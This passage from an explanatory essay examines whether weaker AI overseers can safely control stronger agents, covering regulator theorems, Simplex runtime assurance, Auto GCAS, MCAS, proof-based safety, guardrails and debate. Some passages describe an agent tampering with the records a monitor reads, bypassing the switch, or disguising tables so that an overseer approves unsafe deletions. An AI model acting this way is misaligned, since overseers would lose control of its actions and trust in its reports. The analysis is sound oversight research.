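Few overseers will meet all four conditions. An overseer that can look up the records again whenever a command arrives does not need to store anything. No real system decides optimally, and there is little reason to think that language models store the least information possible. The stored model also contains only the probabilities of different states. The rule for choosing a response can account for what actions do in each state without representing those effects separately.

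### Thermostats and doorstops

The thermostat looks like a counterexample to the original title, because it regulates well by everyday standards without a model of the weather or the house. Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of regulator. They call it error-controlled because it reacts only after something has begun to go wrong. A cow's brain reacts this way when it increases heat production after the blood has cooled, though nerves in the skin usually react to cold air first. Conant and Ashby judged error control inferior because it cannot remove all variation in the outcome, but they claimed that their theorem still covers it.

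The theorem provides no reason to look for a model of the house inside the thermostat. If the system's state is the weather, then on a night when it stays at −5 °C outside, the thermostat turns the heating both on and off in the same state. It is therefore not optimal, and the theorem does not apply to it. If the state includes the temperature of the room, the thermostat's response is more or less a function of the state, but the "model" is then just a rule about when to switch the heating on or off.

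Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that many regulators have no apparent model inside them, and they use a different notion of model. In their setup, a regulator has internal states, acts on an environment and receives signals from its sensors. An observer decides which combined states of regulator and environment count as good, such as those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The regulator is good if there is a set of good combined states that the regulator and environment never leave once they are in it.

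The observer can then attribute beliefs to the regulator. For each of the regulator's internal states, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it within that set, and treats the list as what the regulator believes possible. When the heating is on, for example, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at one of the temperatures that can occur with the heating on. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that each new belief includes every possibility that someone could not rule out if they held the earlier belief, knew how the environment worked and saw the latest sensor reading. They also prove the converse, so a system is a good regulator in this sense if and only if it can be interpreted this way.

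This theorem covers every good regulator in a setting without chance, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it one unchanging belief, that the door is in a good position. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with the model an observer would attribute to a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always start by building a model. An overseer that blocks everything is like the doorstop. By the theorem, an observer can describe this overseer as having beliefs about the database, but the overseer will not predict a failed billing run.

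### What Richens and colleagues prove

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define "model" in a way that allows a model to be wrong. The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the system can take one of at least two actions. Each action has some probability of leading from one state to another. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, and the closer they are to the true values, the better the model. Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change, that the system can get from any state to any other through some series of actions, and that it sees the whole state. They call this system an agent, and an overseer could also be an agent in this sense.

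The system receives goals, each made up of one or more sub-goals in a fixed order. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

A system has failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best chance any system could have. For example, if the best possible chance is 20%, a system that succeeds 18% of the time meets the standard for d = 0.1. The definition does not depend on how the system works or how it was trained.

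Theorem 1 says that the choices of such a system, for n greater than 1, determine an estimate of every transition probability. The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

The proof uses bets. Suppose someone wants to know how likely action a is to produce a certain result in a certain state. They give the system a goal with two alternatives. It can take action a first and must then get the result at most k times in 25 attempts, or it can take another action b first and must then get the result more than k times. The first action shows which bet the system has taken. They repeat the offer for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note where the system switches from "more than k" to "at most k".

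If the true probability is 0.4, the result has a 42% chance of occurring at most 9 times and a 59% chance of occurring at most 10 times. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 must therefore switch at k = 10, which gives an estimate of 10/25, or 0.4. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to return to the state and take the action and one for the result. The opening action adds one more, so 25 attempts need a depth of 51.

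The method needs no access to the system's internal workings, so it could also be used to test what a system knows. Richens and colleagues tried it in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained systems on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and recovered the probabilities from their choices. For goals of depth 600, the average error was 0.155 for the least trained systems and 0.031 for the most trained. The method worked even though every system failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, these systems planned their actions using an explicit model they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that is there, but the claim that a system built without a model must have acquired one still rests on the theorem.

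The theorem proves less than the paper's title might suggest. It shows only that the information is present in the system's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the system uses a model to plan, or settle what the system "knows" in any deeper sense.

### The gap at rare events

The size of the error matters more for an overseer than for most systems. With n = 51 and d = 0.1, the bound is as follows.

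| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error as a multiple of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |

The absolute error shrinks as events become rarer, but the probability shrinks faster. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the guarantee allows an error nearly seven times the probability, so the estimate could be zero or more than seven times the true probability.

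The reason is that a one-in-a-thousand event has a 97.5% chance of not happening in 25 attempts, so any competent system will bet against it. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 has to bet against every event with a probability below about 2.5%. Its choices therefore look the same whether the event happens once in fifty times, once in a thousand or never.

More skill at goals of the same length barely tightens the error bound. Even with a failure rate of zero, the bound for the rare event is still 0.0063 at depth 51. The goals need a depth of about 2,200 before the bound falls to the size of the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for nearly perfect systems with long goals, but it holds only when the event should occur many times during the attempts. At depth 51, the expected number of occurrences is 0.025.

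Competence therefore does not guarantee knowledge of rare events, which an overseer is there to catch. Suppose that restarting the database server corrupts the customer records once in a thousand restarts. An agent that restarts the server routinely could perform very well while treating the corruption as impossible. An overseer that has learned from the same kind of success could make the same mistake, and it would then allow a restart just before the billing run.

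A system may still know more than the bound guarantees. Richens and colleagues conclude only that a system need not have learned some of the rare transitions, and their definition of competence covers more goals than their proof uses. Under one such goal, the system might have to choose between bringing about the rare event and getting nine heads in a row from a fair coin. Under another, the choice might be between the event and eleven heads. Nine heads are about twice as likely as the event and eleven are about half as likely, so a system that chose correctly both times would have to know the event's probability to within a factor of about two. Such choices rarely come up in normal work, so ordinary success is weak evidence that a system knows how likely rare events are, and anyone who wants better evidence has to test the system on such choices deliberately.

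The table "customers_old" presents a different problem, because the theorem assumes that the overseer sees the whole state, and this one sees only the command. Once the billing system depends on the table, deleting it is certain to make billing fail. The bound on the error is zero when P is 0 or 1, so a system that met all the theorem's assumptions would predict the failure. To an overseer that sees only the command, the failure looks like a rare result of deleting tables with "old" in their names.

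### Looking only one step ahead

Theorem 1 is uninformative for goals of depth 1, because its formula then divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about "myopic" systems, which pursue only what happens immediately after their next action. It shows that, even given the choices of a perfect myopic system, each transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. More generally, a system that looks one step ahead has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work or how much worse the others are.

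The database overseer is close to this case if its training rewards only the right verdict on each command. With the original costs, it only has to determine whether the chance of harm is above or below 1 in 501, so it can block a command correctly without distinguishing a chance of one in ten from one in two. It could also take its verdicts from a memorised list, for any command on that list. A long record of correct verdicts therefore does not prove that the overseer has a world model.

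If the company judges the overseer by whether billing still works next week, the overseer's goal is no longer immediate. Even then, Theorem 1 would not apply, because it requires competence at many different goals and this overseer has only one. The proof also requires the ability to steer the database from one state to another, but the overseer can only allow or stop what the agent proposes.

### Which overseers the theorems cover

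The theorem assumes that some series of actions leads from any state to any other. This assumption is common in this branch of mathematics, but it means that nothing is irreversible. The theorem therefore does not cover the damage that a company most wants an overseer to prevent, such as the loss of a database table that has no backup.

The assumption that probabilities never change fails whenever the company reorganises its software. Richens and colleagues discuss what a system needs to cope with such changes, drawing on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. A system that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. A system needs less to achieve many goals in an unchanging environment, because if two things always vary together, it can reach its goals without knowing which causes the other. Suppose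 slow billing runs and long error logs always occur together. An overseer can use either to predict the other, but when an engineer shortens the logs, only an overseer that knows what causes what can tell whether billing will speed up.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the system sees everything. The system sees the current state but not which of several environments it is in, so it has to infer the environment from what has happened so far. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same visible state, a system that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in one than in the other when it reaches that state.

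For example, the command to delete "customers_old" looks the same before and after the company moves billing to a new table. A near-optimal overseer would have to block it before the move and allow it afterwards, so its memory must contain some trace of the move. The theorem also says how different the memories must be. For each environment, take the amount by which the system falls short of the best possible result, and divide it by the cost of a wrong action times the chance of reaching the state. If both ratios are 0.1, the two probability distributions over memories must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. (The full formula also discounts costs that lie further in the future.)

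This result is closer to an overseer's situation, but it proves only that the memory must distinguish the two environments, which a single stored fact could do. To recover transition probabilities from the memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that it contains enough information to predict how well the system could do at a family of additional test goals. The theorem also starts from an overseer that already performs nearly as well as possible in both environments, so a company cannot use it to find out whether its own overseer performs that well.

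Theorem 1 comes closest to covering an overseer that directs. To direct an agent through a long migration, where each client has a different goal that can be reached in several ways, the overseer has to choose sequences of actions whose effects build on one another. Within the theorem's assumptions, it would need a fairly accurate model of the common transitions to do this reliably. This supports the argument that authority must match understanding, at least for the power to direct.

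It also gives more reason to expect a world model in a capable agent than in the overseer that checks its commands, because the agent pursues many long goals while the overseer may only return verdicts. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to make the agent safer. The extracted model would still be least reliable about rare events, unless someone had tested the agent on goals that depend on them.

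## Simple controllers that are safe, and why

A controller that only has to prevent one kind of accident can work with much less knowledge than a system that pursues many goals. Engineers have built such controllers for aircraft, cars and robots, and some of them can override pilots and computer programs that are far more capable. These controllers are the best evidence that an overseer with little understanding can safely hold real power.

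### How the Simplex architecture works

These controllers use runtime assurance, in which one part of a system pursues the task while another checks its commands and replaces any that would be unsafe. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, presents it as a general way to combine a safe algorithm with one that has better features and get the benefits of both.

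Sha's own example was sorting a list. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that a programmer has proved correct. The company runs the fast program first and gives its result to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program confirms this in a single pass. Otherwise, it sorts the list itself. The result is always correct, as long as the fast program can't lose or change any items and a timer stops it if it runs too long.

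A machine that moves needs a check before harm occurs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle that runs many times a second.

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine within its safety limits from there.
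4. If it could, a switch lets the action through. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

For example, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 20 metres from a wall, a crash is already inevitable. The monitor must therefore keep the car out of every state from which a crash is inevitable. Suppose the car is 26 metres from the wall and the complex controller's next command is to hold its speed for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 24 metres away and still need 25 to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes, stopping the car one metre from the wall.

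Let S be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the machine starts in S, every action that passes the check keeps it in S, and so does every action the backup controller takes. By induction, the machine never leaves S.

The proof holds for any complex controller, including a neural network, a careless driver or a program designed to hit the wall. The capability gap between the two controllers therefore makes no difference, as long as the complex one can affect the car only through commands that pass through the switch. Hobbs and colleagues add that a more complicated controller does not make the monitor harder to verify, and that the monitor does not have to be verified again when that controller changes. This is the strongest argument for a limited overseer, because most other forms of oversight get harder as the agent improves.

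Even the backup controller does not have to be fully reliable. The monitor can require it to produce a complete safe path, such as a braking manoeuvre that ends at a standstill, before the machine takes another step. If the backup controller fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one the monitor approved.

### Why a simple core can be better than a vote

The most important thing is a simple, reliable core that can carry out the critical functions. An alternative is to build several complex controllers and let them vote. Foo reports in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on Sha's paper of the same name, that spreading resources over different designs can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture.

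Sha modelled the chance that a program runs without failure for a time t as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that goes into developing it and k is a constant. Set k, C and t to 1, and suppose a company has 10 units of effort. A single program then works with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the company divides the effort among three programs that vote, each works with probability 74%, and at least two of them work 83% of the time, even if their failures are independent. Now let the company spend 5 units on the complex program and 5 on a core that is a tenth as complex. The core works with probability e^(−0.02), or 98%, and while it works the system stays safe whatever the complex program does. The figures are only illustrative, but they give a reason to prefer one simple check to a panel of elaborate ones, wherever a simple check exists.

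### The F-16's ground collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness above the Arizona desert while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell into a dive. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues, who use the system as their main example, report that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

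Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and motion and a digital terrain map to repeatedly compute the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. If that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain, the system overrides the pilot. It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground. The system doesn't need to work out whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, because the predicted path is the same regardless.

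The developers based the timing of the override on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They set the system to wait until the last 1.5 seconds in which a recovery is still possible. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so the override does not count as a nuisance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

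The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. Popular Science reported that two of the rescues took place over Nevada, in January and July 2020, after the pilots passed out. The laboratory also states that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an expected rate, and the count of rescues does not test it because that count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The armed forces seem convinced, however. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that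 the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

Auto GCAS depends on other equipment. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without the system disappeared off the island's east coast during a night mission. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from determining his altitude. The loss renewed calls to install the system. But *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026) quoted a former F-16 instructor who warned against blaming the loss on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails.

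### Shields for systems that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, which is dangerous if the errors happen on a real robot. One remedy is to subtract reward for unsafe behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose the right penalty and that a penalty does not guarantee safe behaviour once the system is in use. Another is a shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe actions during training, use or both. The learner can then explore anything the shield permits. Researchers do not yet know how best to include a shield in training.

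*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex design that protects a mobile robot whose main controller learned to follow paths by copying demonstrations. The robot stayed safe even with deliberately introduced faults. The main drawback of a Simplex monitor is that it may block many harmless actions, because it can allow only those that lead to states from which someone has shown that the backup works, and that region may be small. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by computing it for the current circumstances and by choosing among several backup controllers.

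### Four conditions

Simple controllers of this kind are safe under four conditions.

1. People can state the harm in variables that the monitor senses, such as height above the ground.
2. The monitor's model is accurate for those variables, though it may leave out everything else.
3. A fallback state exists, and the backup controller can reach it from wherever the monitor intervenes.
4. The controller's authority ends at the switch. It can replace an unsafe command, and it hands back control when the danger is over.

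Hobbs and colleagues warn that the monitor's safety guarantees are invalid if the real machine differs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for some error by requiring safety under every disturbance within a stated range. This makes the monitor more cautious, and the guarantee still covers only disturbances within that range.

The controller must also detect when the conditions no longer hold. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, or if the aircraft is refuelling in flight, landing, or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

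### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was also simple. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose higher when it was already high, which could lead to a stall. When a sensor gave a high reading for the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Like Auto GCAS, it acted on its own when its readings crossed a limit, though it was part of the flight controls and not a Simplex monitor.

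The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report on the aircraft describes how Boeing expanded MCAS, which it first designed for rare high-speed manoeuvres. The original version activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the load requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then move the stabiliser more than four times as far, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor although the aircraft had two.

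Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the false readings that triggered MCAS to a replacement sensor misadjusted by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it again with the electric trim switches, and five seconds after he released them MCAS could start again. This happened more than twenty times before the crew lost control. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and survived because they switched off the electric trim. In March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

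MCAS failed the conditions in several ways. The harm it was meant to prevent, a stall, could be defined by a variable it sensed, but it could not detect that the reading was false. Comparing the reading with the second sensor's would have revealed the fault. Lowering the nose is a good response to a stall but not a safe fallback for an aircraft flying normally near the ground. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, but nothing limited their sum, so MCAS could keep lowering the nose.

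Boeing relied on the pilots as the remaining safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company had assumed they would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation, but had tested this in a simulator without the false sensor reading and the many alarms that came with it. The Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, switches off if they disagree, and activates only once each time the angle gets too high. The pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

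The first version of MCAS, before it gained more authority, might have been safe with a single angle sensor, because it needed a second signal and could do little harm. A year of working well as an alarm is likewise little evidence that an AI overseer can safely block commands, so the company needs to check the conditions again before extending the overseer's powers.

### Spending limits, permissions and "do no harm"

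Some rules for AI agents satisfy the conditions almost as well as a rule about height above ground.

| Rule | What the monitor reads | What it must predict | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $1,000 | Payments made and promised | The new total | Refuse the payment |
| Never open the payroll files | The agent's identity and the file's location | Which file the command opens | Refuse access |
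| Keep deleted tables for a year | The command and the date | Whether there is room to store them | Restore the table |
| Do no harm | No complete list exists | Effects on everyone concerned | Depends on the harm |

A monitor can enforce a spending limit with a model that only does addition, but it must still account for states that inevitably lead to breaking the limit. Suppose an agent has spent $930 and signs a one-year contract at $40 a month. The first payment brings the total to $970, which is within the limit, but the company still owes $440, which will break it. The monitor should count the full $480 when the agent signs. It should also reserve money for payments in progress. Otherwise, if two $60 payments arrive together when the total is $930, both will pass the check and bring the total to $1,050.

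Similar reasoning applies to mission-level checks on self-driving cars. Most earlier work on runtime assurance concerned immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead evaluates whether the car could still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after following a high-level command.

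A permission rule controls access to a place, which may not be the same as controlling the information kept there. If someone has left a copy of the payroll in a shared folder, an agent barred from the payroll system can read the copy without breaking the rule. The rule is still worth having because it reliably controls that access, but people have to know what it doesn't cover.

The third rule in the table would have saved the billing run even if the overseer understood nothing about billing. If "delete" only moves a table to storage, the nightly run still fails once, but an administrator can restore "customers_old" the next morning. Keeping deleted tables for a full year also covers the one that the accounts department reads annually. The company has created a fallback state, so the overseer can be much less careful about deletions.

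"Do no harm" fails the first condition because no sensor can measure harm. It was still the first requirement for Auto GCAS, ahead of preventing collisions, and the developers made it usable by splitting it into rules that a computer could check, such as the ban on recoveries during refuelling. This was possible because a fighter jet has a limited number of subsystems and phases of flight. An agent that can write software and send email has no such limited set of situations to write rules for. It could email a customer an accurate invoice or a misleading answer, and only someone who understood the answer would object to it. A learned approver can try to judge such cases, but then safety depends on what the approver understands.

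The car in the Simplex example cannot reprogram its monitor or move the wall, but an agent with broad access to a computer might be able to change the records the monitor reads, or reach the outside world by a route that bypasses the switch. If it can, the proof no longer applies. The monitor therefore has to run on a system the agent cannot alter, and every action with consequences has to go through the monitor.

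### Kill switches and rollbacks

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an analysis of how the EU's AI Act deals with agents, gives reasons to doubt that an emergency stop will always work, even though a very limited overseer would seem able to operate one. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to foresee and specify those events. For an agent that works on its own in new situations, often nobody can, and then the condition that the controller has a variable to watch is not met. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state. After an irreversible action there may be no such state, so the condition that the controller has a fallback may not be met either.

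They apply the same criticism to the safe-state requirement in Article 14 of the Act. They say the Article rests on the naive assumptions that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible. They also find that the Act does not clearly require organisations that use a system to carry out the oversight measures its provider specifies.

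A company can avoid the objection, which holds for a list of forbidden events, by listing what the agent may do and stopping it at anything else. The trigger is then easy to specify, however strange the event. This will also block some harmless actions, few for an agent that processes refunds but very many for one that does open-ended research. Similarly, because a company can't reverse an email, it can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that there is time to cancel them. Measures like these make more of an agent's work meet the conditions, but they also remove some of the speed and independence that made the agent useful.

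### An explicit world model and a proof

Two research proposals try to extend such checks to harms that can't be specified in current monitors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the first, which has three components.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
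- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

An AI system may help write the model and search for the proof, because a short program can check a finished proof, which is much easier than finding one. The checker doesn't need to understand databases or power stations, because that knowledge is in the world model, which people can read and correct. In the invented company, the model would include the programs, the tables and the links between them. The agent could delete "customers_old" only with a proof that every program would still run.

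The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, took up the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple has led. The programme aimed to develop languages and tools for building such models and to try them in areas such as energy and transport. Mathematical proofs about software and about machines with well-understood physics already exist, but no one appears to have built a verified world model broad enough for a general-purpose agent that deals with people.

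The main objection is that a proof is only about the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody has the models or measurements needed for strong real-world guarantees against many of the harms people fear most, such as those involving biology. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model omits something that matters, the total risk could be about one in a thousand, and a better proof won't reduce it. The specification also has to define acceptable effects, so it has the same difficulty as "do no harm". The proposal looks strongest for the kinds of system in which Simplex already works, where it could cover larger machines and more complicated rules.

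### A guardrail that has no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a different kind of overseer in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. People could ask the question in ordinary language, so they wouldn't have to define every harm as a sensor reading.

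*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues (2024), describes how such a guardrail could be cautious when it is uncertain which theory is true. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability given the data by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to the theory that nothing reads "customers_old" and 10% to the theory that billing reads it. Deletion has a 0.1% chance of doing harm under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second. The products are 0.0009 and 0.099, so the guardrail uses the second theory and puts the risk at 99%, whereas the average over both theories would be about 10%. The paper proves that the cautious estimate will not be lower than the true risk if there is enough data of a suitably regular kind and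 the true theory is among those considered. The guarantees are weaker when the data depend on one another, as when an agent's earlier actions affect what happens next.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The work is still at the research stage, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that such a guardrail gives reliable probabilities for a leading AI agent's actions.

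The main objection is that no computer can consider every plausible theory of the world, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and the proof does not cover the network's errors. Those errors are likely to be worst for unusual actions, because there is little data about them. An agent that tries many plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates. The guardrail's lack of goals removes one reason for it to give false answers, but does not make its answers accurate. Unlike the monitor in a Simplex design, the guardrail would need a good understanding of whatever the agent might do.

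## Judging work the overseer could not have done itself

An overseer weaker than its agent will not understand everything the agent might do, but checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 attempts, while checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If most of an agent's work were like this, an overseer could judge work far beyond its own ability.

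### Where checking is easier than doing

An overseer can check some work that it could not have done itself, such as mathematical proofs and computer programs with complete tests. Suppose the agent in the invented company writes a function that gives the tax rate for each of 40 country codes. An overseer that can't program can still run the function on all 40 codes and compare the results with the official list.

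Complete tests are rare, however. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so testers try only a few. The tests can also be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI systems argued about programs from a popular set of coding problems, and the arguments exposed tests that did not match the written task.

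A plan is hardest to check when its effects appear later. Suppose the agent proposes in July to reorganise the customer tables. The plan reads well, the overseer approves it, and in January the accounts department's annual report fails. In July the overseer had no result to check, so it had to predict one, which takes much the same knowledge as writing a good plan. It could have checked the actual result in January, but only if the company had already carried out the plan.

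It is also easier to show that a plan has a flaw than that it has none. An overseer can reject a plan after finding one program it would break, but to approve the plan with confidence, the overseer has to consider every program, including any that nobody has listed. If it finds no flaw, the plan may be sound, or the overseer may not know enough to find one.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that models that solved 60–74% of a set of problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76–91% of the time. Comparing these figures overstates the advantage of checking, because guessing often gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question but almost never produces a correct program. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and others in which models often could not show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even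 when they could write a correct one from scratch.

Extra time can make up for some lack of ability. In *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that an amateur chess player can understand a stronger player's move after spending a few hours studying the alternatives. He suggested that people study only the most informative decisions this closely. That works for training, where a sample is enough, but an overseer that must approve every command can't spend hours on each.

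### What the agent knows and the judge does not

In 2016 Christiano also described the informed oversight problem, which is how to reward an agent correctly when it knows something about its own action that the overseer does not. Plagiarism is a standard example. An agent submits a story copied from an obscure magazine that the judge has never seen. Even if the judge is far better read and a better writer than the agent, it will praise the story as original. More ability would not help much, because the judge does not know that the magazine already published the story.

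Now suppose the company trains its database agent on the overseer's verdicts. The agent tries many ways of cleaning up. Sometimes it finds out what reads a table before deleting it, and sometimes it renames the table so that it looks unused and then deletes it. The overseer sees only the commands, so it approves both methods. Renaming takes less work, so the agent will learn to rename tables, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone.

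The judge can also disapprove of good work. In an example that Christiano gave Davey, a phone interrupts its owner's call and annoys the owner. If the phone understands the consequences of interruptions much better than the owner does, it may know that this one was necessary, and the owner's annoyance is then a poor guide to how the phone should behave.

An overseer can ask the agent what it knows, but the agent's answers need not reveal everything its network represents. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, called the task of drawing out this hidden knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" and explained in a 2021 report why it is difficult.

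The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people can see only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a perfect picture of it in front of the lens. The system may well represent the theft internally, since it has to model what happens in the vault, but the people watching see no change. They want to train it to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

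They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two different habits would produce correct answers in all of those cases: reporting what the system's own model represents, or predicting what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two habits give different answers only when the camera misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly, so more examples of the same kind do not help. The report describes many changes to the training and a way each could fail, and nobody seems to have published a general solution since.

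The same could happen with "customers_old". An agent trained on administrators' ratings of its answers might say that nothing reads the table, because the administrators believe that.

### How a debate works

Debate is meant to bring out such knowledge by rewarding a second system for revealing it. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. A debate about the table might run as follows.

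1. The judge asks whether it is safe to delete "customers_old".
2. One system argues that it is safe and the other that it is not. Only the winner will receive a reward.
3. The first system claims that none of the company's 1,000 programs reads the table. Its opponent replies that the billing program does.
4. The first system answers that billing switched to a new table in March. Its opponent replies that line 212 of billing's settings file still names the old one.
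5. The judge opens the file, reads line 212 and decides.

The judge could ignore 999 programs because an opponent rewarded for finding flaws would have mentioned a better program if it knew of one. If each round narrows the dispute to a tenth of its previous size, three rounds reduce 1,000 records to one, and six rounds reduce a million to one. The judge relies on the rivalry between the two systems to expose flaws in everything it does not check, so a debate fails if both systems overlook the same flaw.

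Debate greatly reduces what the judge must know, but the judge still has to judge the last claim correctly. Here it must be able to open the file and know that this is the one billing uses, not a leftover copy. If it can't open the file, it has only one system's word against the other's. Even if it judges such final claims correctly 90% of the time, its verdicts may be less reliable, because a system that has learned the judge's weak spots can steer the dispute towards them.

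### The guarantee and the objection to it

Irving and his co-authors used computational complexity theory to prove which questions a judge can settle through debate. They assumed that the judge's computing time can grow only as a fixed power of the length of the question. When such a judge hears from one system, it can settle questions whose answers come with a short, checkable proof. With two ideal debaters, it can settle every question that a computer could answer using memory limited in the same way, however long the computer took.

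For example, to prove that White can win from a certain position in a long board game, someone might have to consider more lines of play than there are atoms in the universe. But if two perfect players play the position out, the judge only has to follow one game and see who won.

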